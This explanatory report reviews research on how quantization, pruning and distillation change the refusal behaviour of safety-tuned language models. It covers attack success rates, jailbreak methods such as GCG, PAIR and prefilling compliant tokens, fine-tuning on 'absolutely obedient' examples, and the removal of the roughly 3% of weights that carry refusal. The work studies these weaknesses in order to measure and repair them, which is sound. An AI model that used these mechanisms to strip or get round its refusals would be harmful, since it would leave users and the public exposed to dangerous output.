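# Restoring safety in compressed language models: methods, costs and how to test them

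## What are safety fine-tuning and model compression?

A language model is a program that predicts the next *token* of a text (roughly a short word or part of one) from the text before it. It computes the prediction using billions of stored numbers, called *weights*, which are held in matrices arranged in layers. The numbers passed from one layer to the next are called *activations*. Developers first train the weights on a very large body of text. After this stage, the model will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would a harmless request. *Safety fine-tuning* is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output.

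*Model compression* shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Engineers can store each weight with fewer bits (quantization), set weights to zero or cut out whole parts (pruning), or train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Each method alters or replaces the weights that safety fine-tuning adjusted, and can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its general ability barely changes.

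### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is supervised. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a safe answer, and train the model to give each token of that answer a higher probability. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes this as the first step, in which adversarial prompts and safe demonstrations are added to the general fine-tuning data.

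Writing good answers is slow, though, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used them to fine-tune GPT-3. After a round of supervised training, the model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give the preferred answer the higher score. They usually assume that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase its answers' scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started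 as. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

Meta added a reward model specifically for safety. It also used context distillation, in which the developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

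RLHF is a cumbersome procedure with several networks in play at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, matters here because several of the repairs for compressed models use it. For a single prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l, the loss that training tries to reduce is

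$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen *reference model*, normally a copy of the starting point. The difference between their logarithms, d(y), is the answer's *log-ratio*, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference on that answer. The constant β has the same role as the drift penalty in RLHF.

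A separate reward model is unnecessary because the reward can be written in terms of the model itself. If a model is the optimal solution to the RLHF problem, the reward of any answer equals β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. People's preferences depend on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels.

Suppose the prompt is harmful, y_w is a refusal and y_l is a compliant answer. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the refusal (about 7.4 times as probable as before) and −3 for the compliant answer (about a twentieth as probable). With β = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. This pair also now has less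 effect on the weights, since Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's effect is proportional to how badly the model still orders its two answers.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, although the refusal would then be *less* probable than before training. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that a model refuses more often, so its refusals still need to be tested.

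Any of these kinds of training can update all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way to reduce this. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and learn only a correction to it, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices. The layer then uses W₀ + BA. Practitioners call B and A together an *adapter*. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, meaning that B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% of that. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ once, and the model runs as fast as before. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion *parameters* (roughly, weights), LoRA cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

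### Quantization

A full-precision model usually stores each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values, while four bits allow only 16 values. To convert weights to four bits, a program chooses a step size for a group of weights, divides each weight by the step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores the whole numbers with the step size.

Suppose the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04 are to be stored as signed 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. A step of 0.1 is large enough to fit all four in that range. Dividing the weights by the step gives 1.2, −7, 3.3 and 0.4, which round to 1, −7, 3 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these integers by the step and uses 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. The −0.70 is unchanged, but the 0.04 has become zero. On a 2-bit grid with the values −0.7, 0 and 0.7, every weight except −0.70 would round to zero.

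Quantization saves memory. A model with 14 billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 7 at 4 bits, plus a little for the step sizes. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published speed and accuracy figures, notes that models with 9 to 20 billion parameters fit on one data-centre graphics processor at 16 bits and on one consumer card after quantization. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) explains that the widely used *weight-only* variety stores the weights at 2 to 8 bits but still does the arithmetic at full precision. Other varieties round the activations too.

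The labels on quantized models can be confusing because they refer to different kinds of things. INT4, FP8 and NVFP4 are number formats, while GPTQ and AWQ are procedures for choosing the rounded values. A label such as q3_K_M, common on models for home computers, refers to a fixed mixture of formats across the model's matrices rather than a single bit width.

*Post-training quantization* rounds the weights of a finished model, with little or no further training. *Quantization-aware training* simulates the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work once rounded. This extra training takes more compute. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety in quantized models, classifies four methods this way: AWQ is post-training without any fine-tuning, AQLM is post-training with some, LLM-QAT is quantization-aware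 and trains all the weights, and QLoRA is quantization-aware but trains only a LoRA adapter beside a frozen quantized model. If someone later merges such an adapter into the 4-bit weights, the result must be rounded again, which can erase small corrections. With a rounding step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.1 with a learned correction of 0.03 becomes 0.13, which rounds back to 0.1.

Losing the 0.04 in the example is harmless if the activation it multiplies is usually near zero, but serious if that activation is large. A compression method measures the activations by running a small set of texts, called *calibration data*, through the full-precision model. It then picks steps and roundings that keep the error low where the activations are large.

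Calibration can decide whether a quantized model works at all. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested quantized models from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Several low-bit versions of the small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of 164 coding tasks. When three of them were rebuilt with calibration and no other changes, they solved between 76 and 113. Calibration isn't always necessary, since the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model worked without it.

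The calibration texts in that experiment were either 100 short passages from Wikipedia articles or a file of Python code. Such texts contain almost nothing about declining a request. Ferrara (2026) makes a similar point about social bias in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*: people choose calibration data to preserve capability, so nothing in the procedure protects a property that the data don't exercise.

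Papers differ in what they call calibration data, which affects how to read the safety studies. Chen and colleagues use "calibration dataset" to include texts on which a quantization method fine-tunes the model, and they list AWQ as needing none. Patodiya counts AWQ among the calibration methods because it uses sample activations. In this report, calibration data are the texts a method uses to decide what to preserve, so AWQ is a method that uses them. Training on texts can change a model's behaviour much more, for better or worse, than using them only for measurement.

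### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and *sparsity* is the share of weights that are zero. *Unstructured* pruning can zero any weight, so it can choose the least important ones, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. The *2:4* pattern is a compromise that allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four neighbours, and recent NVIDIA processors have circuits that use this pattern to run faster. *Structured* pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary model.

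The obvious rule is to remove the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain why it does badly on language models. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters a few activations run about 100 times larger than the rest, so a tiny weight on one of those inputs can matter more than a big weight elsewhere. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by

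$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

the size of the weight that connects input j to output i, times the norm of that input (the square root of the sum of its squared values) over the calibration data. Within the weights that feed each output, Wanda zeroes those with the lowest scores.

If the four weights from before feed one output and their inputs have norms of 10, 1, 1 and 20, their Wanda scores are 1.2, 0.70, 0.33 and 0.80. At 50% sparsity, pruning by size alone would delete 0.12 and 0.04, but Wanda deletes −0.70 and 0.33. Which weights survive therefore depends on the calibration data, and a weight that matters mainly for refusing harmful requests may score low on texts that contain no such requests.

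Wanda needs no retraining and does not change the remaining weights. SparseGPT, an older method, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions, which takes more computation. For calibration, Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. They measured mean accuracy over seven language tasks, none of which involves refusing requests. At 50% unstructured sparsity, Wanda reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from 59.7% to 56.2%, while pruning by weight size reduced it to 51.1%. With the stricter 2:4 pattern, Wanda reduced it to 48.8%. Unstructured pruning barely changed the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version (67.1% before, 67.0% after).

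Unlike the other two techniques, distillation trains a new set of weights. A small *student* model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a large *teacher*, or trains on text the teacher generated. The student can pick up the teacher's refusals only if the training prompts include some that the teacher refuses. Developers often combine the techniques. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made by structured pruning followed by distillation, which repairs some of the damage from pruning. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, an open family of models, used distillation to add small versions and then released those at several precisions, down to 3-bit integers.

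### How common compressed models are

Quantized models are quite common, and their share of downloads is rising. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that quantized models made up 1.1% in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025 up to August. The share among chat models is probably higher, because the figures cover the most-downloaded models of each week, including image generators, speech models and older text classifiers. Downloads are also only a proxy for use, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

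Patodiya writes that people who run models on their own machines now usually choose a quantized file. Ferrara claims that almost every language model with a broad audience is quantized. This is plausible but hard to check, because he gives no figure and commercial providers seldom disclose the precision at which they serve their models.

### The basic measures

The standard measure of safety is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A lower rate means a safer model. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful instructions, so a model that complies with 52 of them scores 10%. The term "attack" is slightly misleading, since many tests use plain harmful requests with no trickery.

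The rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Chen and colleagues report 0.3% for the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat in their basic test. When they varied the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, the same model scored between 18.2% and 29.8%. A comparison before and after compression is therefore valid only if the prompts and settings stay the same.

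Researchers must also decide whether each answer is harmful. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" is easy but unreliable, because a model may apologise and then comply, or produce gibberish that neither refuses nor helps. Most researchers now use a *judge model*, a second language model that labels the answers. Chen and colleagues use two in their additional checks: a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, which labels answers as harmful or not harmful, and GPT-4, which grades harmfulness from 1 to 5.

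*Utility* is performance on ordinary tasks. Some studies measure it by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and others by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Two common tests for chat models are MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed older model on 805 questions.

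A repair can reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the model refuse everything. General benchmarks may not reveal this, because few of their questions sound dangerous. Evaluations therefore need a separate measure of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The most informative test items are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

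## How much safety does compression remove?

Published estimates range from no loss to about 95 percentage points. The largest figures come from experiments that also fine-tuned the model or changed how it picks tokens, so they include effects besides those of compression. When researchers changed little besides the precision, they mostly found shifts of a few points at 4 bits, sometimes towards more refusal. They found larger losses at 2 or 3 bits and in some very small models.

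In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested compressed models on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. They found moderate quantization largely benign, according to a summary by Abbas, Zia and Windridge in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). *Silent Alarm* (2026) adds that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest because it covered only two post-training quantization methods and its models are more than two years old.

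### The largest reported losses

The most alarming figures come from Chen and colleagues, whose paper also proposes a repair. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct to 8 and 4 bits with AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, then tested the quantized models on AdvBench. Before quantization, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama-2 and 9.2% for Gemma.

AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all train on some text, so each was tested with three kinds of data: harmless conversations from the UltraChat collection, ten examples that contain nothing toxic but teach the model to be "absolutely obedient", and ten harmful requests with harmful answers. With the UltraChat data, the 4-bit versions of Llama-2 reached attack success rates of 16.9% to 42.3%, and those of Gemma reached 20.7% to 39.4%. Utility barely changed. Llama-2 scored 6.65 on MT-Bench before compression, and its 4-bit versions scored between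 6.40 and 6.71.

A jump from 0.3% to 42.3% with almost no loss of ability would be serious for anyone who runs a quantized model, but how much of it is due to quantization?

AWQ is the easiest case to check because it involves no training. Chen and colleagues tested it under six sampling settings and reported the worst result, which was 42.4% for 4-bit Llama-2. The full-precision model's rate also rises under these settings, reaching 25.1% in the same setting, so the relevant comparison for 42.4% is 25.1% rather than 0.3%. Within each setting, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama-2's rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points and Gemma's by 5.7 to 7.5 points. Llama-2 looks much safer than Gemma in the basic test but much less safe in this one.

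Elsewhere, the paper compares bit-widths and reports a rate of only 17.4% for Llama-2 with 4-bit AWQ and 10.5% with 8-bit AWQ. It doesn't give the sampling settings. If these figures come from the basic test, 4-bit AWQ alone raised Llama-2's rate by about 17 points. The paper also reports 19.2% for LLM.int8(), 23.9% for NF4 and 35.2% for FP4, three formats from the popular bitsandbytes library that need no training, but again without a full-precision score under the same conditions. Rounding probably did weaken Llama-2's refusals, but the paper doesn't establish by how much.

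The results for the other methods still need to be compared with those of a full-precision model fine-tuned on the same data. Chen and colleagues report this control for the obedience and harmful data, but their table leaves the cell for the harmless data blank. The table below shows their 4-bit attack success rates (in per cent) beside these controls.

| | Llama-2, harmless data | Llama-2, obedience data | Llama-2, harmful data | Gemma, harmless data | Gemma, obedience data | Gemma, harmful data |
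|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, fine-tuned | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 | not reported | 59.1 | 42.3 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

Ten harmful examples raised the full-precision Llama-2 control from 0.3% to 50.0%, and the quantized versions scored 21 to 35 points higher. With 100 harmful examples the gap shrank, with the control at 80.3% and the 4-bit versions at 81.9% to 95.7%. For Gemma the gap almost vanished, and AQLM, at 66.0%, was slightly safer than the control, at 70.0%. These gaps are not entirely due to rounding, because the methods also differ in which weights they train. The obedience figures have a further complication, because those models were tested with a system prompt that also demanded absolute obedience.

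The results with harmless data matter most in practice, because few people quantize a model with harmful examples. Without a control, nobody can tell how much of the rise to 16.9–42.3% would have happened at full precision. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even slight fine-tuning can weaken a full-precision model's safety. Their 8-bit results also suggest that training is a large part of the cause. Rounding errors are far smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so the 8-bit versions should be much safer if rounding were the main problem. But with harmless data, the rate fell only from 18.5% to 17.1% for AQLM, from 16.9% to 15.1% for LLM-QAT and from 42.3% to 41.7% for QLoRA.

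The amount of harmless training data is also unclear. The set-up description lists ten UltraChat conversations, but a later table for a closely related experiment lists UltraChat_200k, a far larger dataset.

### Smaller and less consistent losses

Other studies find much less damage at 4 bits. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, built a test of 1,067 English questions, chosen because a language model rated them as likely to be refused and then filtered by hand. They compared several quantization methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has had little safety training. A judge model gave these shares of *safe* answers, so here higher is better:

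| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some of the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral, so the Llama results alone are a poor guide to choosing a method for Mistral. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits.

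Kharinaev and colleagues also had five linguists label the answers of four Llama versions. The linguists judged 7.4% of answers unsafe at full precision, 7.8% with 4-bit QUIK and 13.5% with 2-bit QuIP#. For comparison, 37.0% were unsafe in a version whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. The 2-bit model also produced gibberish or repetition in 6.3% of cases, up from 0.7%, so its general quality fell along with its safety. The judge model agreed with the linguists 92% of the time, which gives some support to the automatic scores for the other versions. The study later grew to 66 quantized variants, and Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that no method was consistently the safest in the larger set either.

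Abbas and colleagues tested smaller models, between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on the same AdvBench requests that Chen and colleagues used. They compared eight models at 16 bits with their LLM.int8() and NF4 versions, with no training and with the same prompts and settings. The 4-bit NF4 versions failed to refuse an additional 4.7% of the requests on average, according to a keyword detector. But an answer that isn't a refusal is not always harmful, particularly from models this small. After correcting the scores with labels from two people, they estimated that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points.

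The eight models varied widely around that average. SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest, failed to refuse 18.5 points more often at 4 bits, while Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B changed by less than one point. At 8 bits, the only significant change was a 10.2-point increase in refusals by SmolLM2-1.7B.

Further audits in 2026 show the same spread. Kaya reports that Kadadekar found changes in refusal of as much as 57 points in AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit versions, but no more than 3 points in any version in the mixed 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Prasad and Pal found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety for most models, and that sampling temperature had a larger effect. Averaging all these studies would mean little because the models and methods differ so much.

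### When compression increases refusal

Several studies report that compression made a model harder to misuse. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, but the effect does occur.

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested Vicuna-13B and its 4-bit versions with 56 harmful questions of graded severity. When asked the questions plainly, the original model complied with 33.9% and the AWQ version with 44.6%, as judged by people. The difference is six questions, which chance could easily produce. The AWQ version resisted more elaborate jailbreaks better than the original did. GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that breaks a model's refusal, succeeded on 92.9% of questions with the original and 66.1% with the AWQ version. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 94.6% to 85.7%.

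Attack success dropped more when prompts built against the original model were reused. GCG succeeded only 42.9% of the time on the AWQ version, and PAIR 66.1%. This is weak evidence of safety, because attackers tune such prompts to one model and almost any change to the weights will make some of them less effective. Anyone who has the quantized model can also attack it directly.

Kumar and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that they found both quantization and fine-tuning notably reduced resistance to jailbreaks. Belkhiter and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' finding that an automated attack called TAP succeeded more often on a quantized Llama model. The two studies used different models and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

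Pruning can also increase refusal, at least at low sparsity. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to zero 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models, without retraining. They inserted 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates, for 2,250 prompts per model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, initially the safest model, refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but at 30% it did worse than before pruning. Vicuna also improved, while Mistral, the least safe, hardly changed. The researchers counted incomplete and incorrect answers as successful attacks, so the gain can't have come from the pruned model answering badly.

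Hasan and colleagues' other tests add little. When they put AdvBench requests into the same templates, the unpruned Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the version at 20% sparsity refused 5,706. They also ran the GCG attack on ten requests per model. It succeeded four times against the unpruned model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. They report the result at 30% as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives 0.087 for the same counts, and the result at 30% was one of four comparisons.

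The pruning was also very light. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama-2-7B, so 20% sparsity in those layers removes less than 7% of the model. The researchers chose these layers because pruning other layers, or all of them, helped safety less. The main result shows that a small change to the weights can make a model refuse more jailbreaks, but not that a model pruned enough to save much memory will be safer.

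Kaya reports the clearest case of increased refusal and gives the most direct explanation of why studies disagree. In a pre-registered study, he compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized versions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

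Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the same prompts. Kaya then used a different set of harmful requests and started each of the model's replies with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, taken from a copy of the model without its refusal behaviour. The 4-bit version produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, but this estimate is much less certain (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test. A researcher who used only one of these models or tests could have concluded that 4-bit quantization harms safety, improves it or has no effect.

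One possible explanation is that any disturbance of the weights affects refusal. To test this, Kaya replaced the rounding error (the difference between the rounded and original weights) with other errors of the same size, either shuffled copies of the real error or random noise. Individual replacements moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift, and making the error larger or smaller changed the shift roughly in proportion.

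The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular rounding error, which differs between models and between quantization programs. The Q4_K_M versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, made with a different program, showed no shift. Kaya tested only three small models and always had them choose the most probable next token, so the finding still needs to be tested on larger models and under ordinary sampling.

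His 8-bit versions predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but the judge's label still changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. A list of prompts that a model refused before quantization and answered afterwards is therefore not, by itself, proof that the model became less safe.

### Bit-width, sparsity, model size and calibration data

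Safety losses tend to grow below 4 bits. The best evidence in the paper by Chen and colleagues is a comparison across bit-widths, because only the precision changes while each method's training data stays the same. For Llama-2 with harmless data, AQLM's attack success rate was 17.1% at 8 bits, 18.5% at 4, 28.6% at 3 and 40.1% at 2. QLoRA's rates at the same bit-widths were 41.7%, 42.3%, 67.3% and 82.0%. Chen and colleagues write that the steepest rise comes between 4 and 3 bits, but their figures show this for only two of the four methods. For AQLM and LLM-QAT, the rise from 3 to 2 bits was slightly larger.

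A similar threshold appears when engineers quantize the *key-value cache*, the stored activations that let a model avoid recomputing earlier parts of a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested nine models at six bit-widths. On a small set of prompts, DeepSeek-7B reversed 5.9% of its refusals with 4-bit storage, 64.7% with 3-bit and 76.5% with 2-bit. The threshold varied between models, and no bit-width was safe for all of them. At low precision, the models refused more safe requests and complied with more unsafe ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart.

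Compressing a model to fewer bits doesn't always make it refuse less. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a recent model, at precisions from 16 bits down to an average of 1.13 bits per weight. The model refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every precision, even though its score on a general knowledge test fell from 95.2% to 87.7% at the lowest precision. Bias in its open-ended answers did get worse. Versions of the same model with the same number of bits can also differ in safety. Three of Kaya's 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers 4.1 to 8.0 points more often than the original, while a fourth, in the MXFP4 format, showed no shift.

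Size may help explain why the 27-billion-parameter model held up. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) quantized two Qwen3 models and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Simple 4-bit rounding raised the 4-billion-parameter model's compliance from 14.7% to 19.0%, while AWQ lowered it to 11.0%. The same rounding raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%.

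The smaller model had largely broken down, though. Its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and 42% of its answers to the unsafe requests were repetitive enough to be classed as incoherent. Since 77.6% of the answers were marked as compliant, at least 19.5% must have been both incoherent and marked as compliant, which is nearly as large as the whole 20.9-point increase. Some repetitive answers may still contain harmful material, but the increase can't be read as purely a loss of safety.

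A model's size is at best a weak predictor of how much safety it loses to compression. The three models in Kaya's study are about the same size but reacted in three different ways, and in Abbas and colleagues' study the largest model lost the most refusals.

There is less evidence on sparsity. Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, and for Llama-2 the safety benefit had turned into a loss by 30% sparsity. Practical pruning often removes half of all the weights, so tests at 10% to 30% are a poor guide to its effects. Pruned vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show safety losses.

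When a method trains on its calibration data, the content of that data can affect safety more than the precision does. With AQLM at 4 bits, replacing harmless data with ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 58.9 points. Going from 8 bits to 4 with the harmless data raised it by 1.4 points. The effect of calibration texts is less clear when a method uses them only for measurement. Kaya compared plain rounding with AWQ, which uses such texts to rescale the weights before rounding them. Both stored the weights in the same 4-bit format, but AWQ removed the shift in Llama-3.2-3B and not the one in Qwen2.5-3B. He did not try AWQ with different texts, so it is unclear whether the texts or the rescaling made the difference.

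## Why can safety fail while ability holds?

Researchers have three main explanations. Compression methods may preserve only the behaviour that their calibration texts trigger. Refusal may depend on a small set of weights that compression damages. Models may also refuse by such a narrow margin that a small error makes them answer. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about repairs.

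### What compression methods try to preserve

Pruning methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT try to keep each layer's output the same on the calibration data. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, write this goal as choosing a mask M of zeros and ones that minimizes

$$\lVert WX - (M \odot W)X \rVert_F^2$$

Here W is the layer's weight matrix, X holds the activations that reach the layer on the calibration data, and M ⊙ W is the matrix after pruning. The expression is the sum of squared errors in the layer's output over the calibration tokens. If one token in a thousand comes from a harmful request, errors on such requests make up roughly a thousandth of the total. If the calibration texts contain no harmful requests, the total doesn't include those errors at all. Quantization methods that use calibration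 data are designed to minimize much the same sum, with rounded weights in place of M ⊙ W.

In the earlier pruning example, Wanda deleted the weight −0.70 because its input had a norm of only 1 on the calibration texts. If the same input had a norm of 30 on harmful requests, the weight's score there would be 21 instead of 0.70. Wanda would still delete the weight, because it computes scores from the calibration texts, which don't include those requests.

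If this explanation is right, adding refusals to the calibration data should reduce the damage. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to prune half the weights of two chat models, once with ordinary instructions as calibration data and once with harmful requests that a model had refused. The table shows attack success rates (in per cent) on 100 AdvBench requests, sent either alone or with a suffix designed to break refusals.

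| | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, suffix | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 16 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Pruned, ordinary calibration | 17 | 24 | 4 | 13 |
| Pruned, refusal calibration | 17 | 13 | 1 | 4 |

Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the loss under the suffix attack. It also reduced average accuracy on five ordinary tasks by about 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 points for Llama-3, compared with ordinary calibration. Both results fit the explanation. However, the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, and Chhabra and Khalili detected refusals by keyword.

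Kaya found evidence in his three small models against the simpler account that compression damages everything a little, refusals included. He measured ability by the likelihood that each quantized model assigned to the original's answers to harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood at 4 bits but had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. He also built a version of that model with only half the rounding error. Its log-likelihood fell by 0.005 per token, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, yet it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare compression methods by accuracy or perplexity. They can therefore easily miss a change like this, whether compliance rises or falls.

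The calibration objective explains why compression doesn't protect refusal, but not why refusal would be more fragile than the many other behaviours that calibration texts leave out, or why some models refuse more after compression. The explanation also doesn't apply to Kaya's main 4-bit format, which used plain rounding with no calibration objective.

### Where safety sits in the weights

Refusal would be especially fragile if it depended on few weights. To look for such weights, Wei and colleagues scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat on two datasets, one pairing harmful instructions with refusals and the other pairing ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. For their main score, they multiplied each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and took the absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to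 zero. They selected weights that ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

These safety-critical weights made up about 3% of the model. When the researchers removed them, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. The researchers also split each weight matrix into simple components and found that about 2.5% of the components had a similar role.

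A score above 50% can still mean a substantial loss of ability. Three of the six tasks offer two choices and three offer about four, so random guessing would score around 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove nearly 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. The result covers only the Llama-2-Chat family. Wei and colleagues also identified refusals by stock phrases, so they would have counted incoherent answers as successful attacks.

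In other experiments, they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first setting aside those that also mattered for ordinary answers. Accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing are therefore also necessary for producing sensible text at all. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful. The overlap between safety and utility was smaller in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

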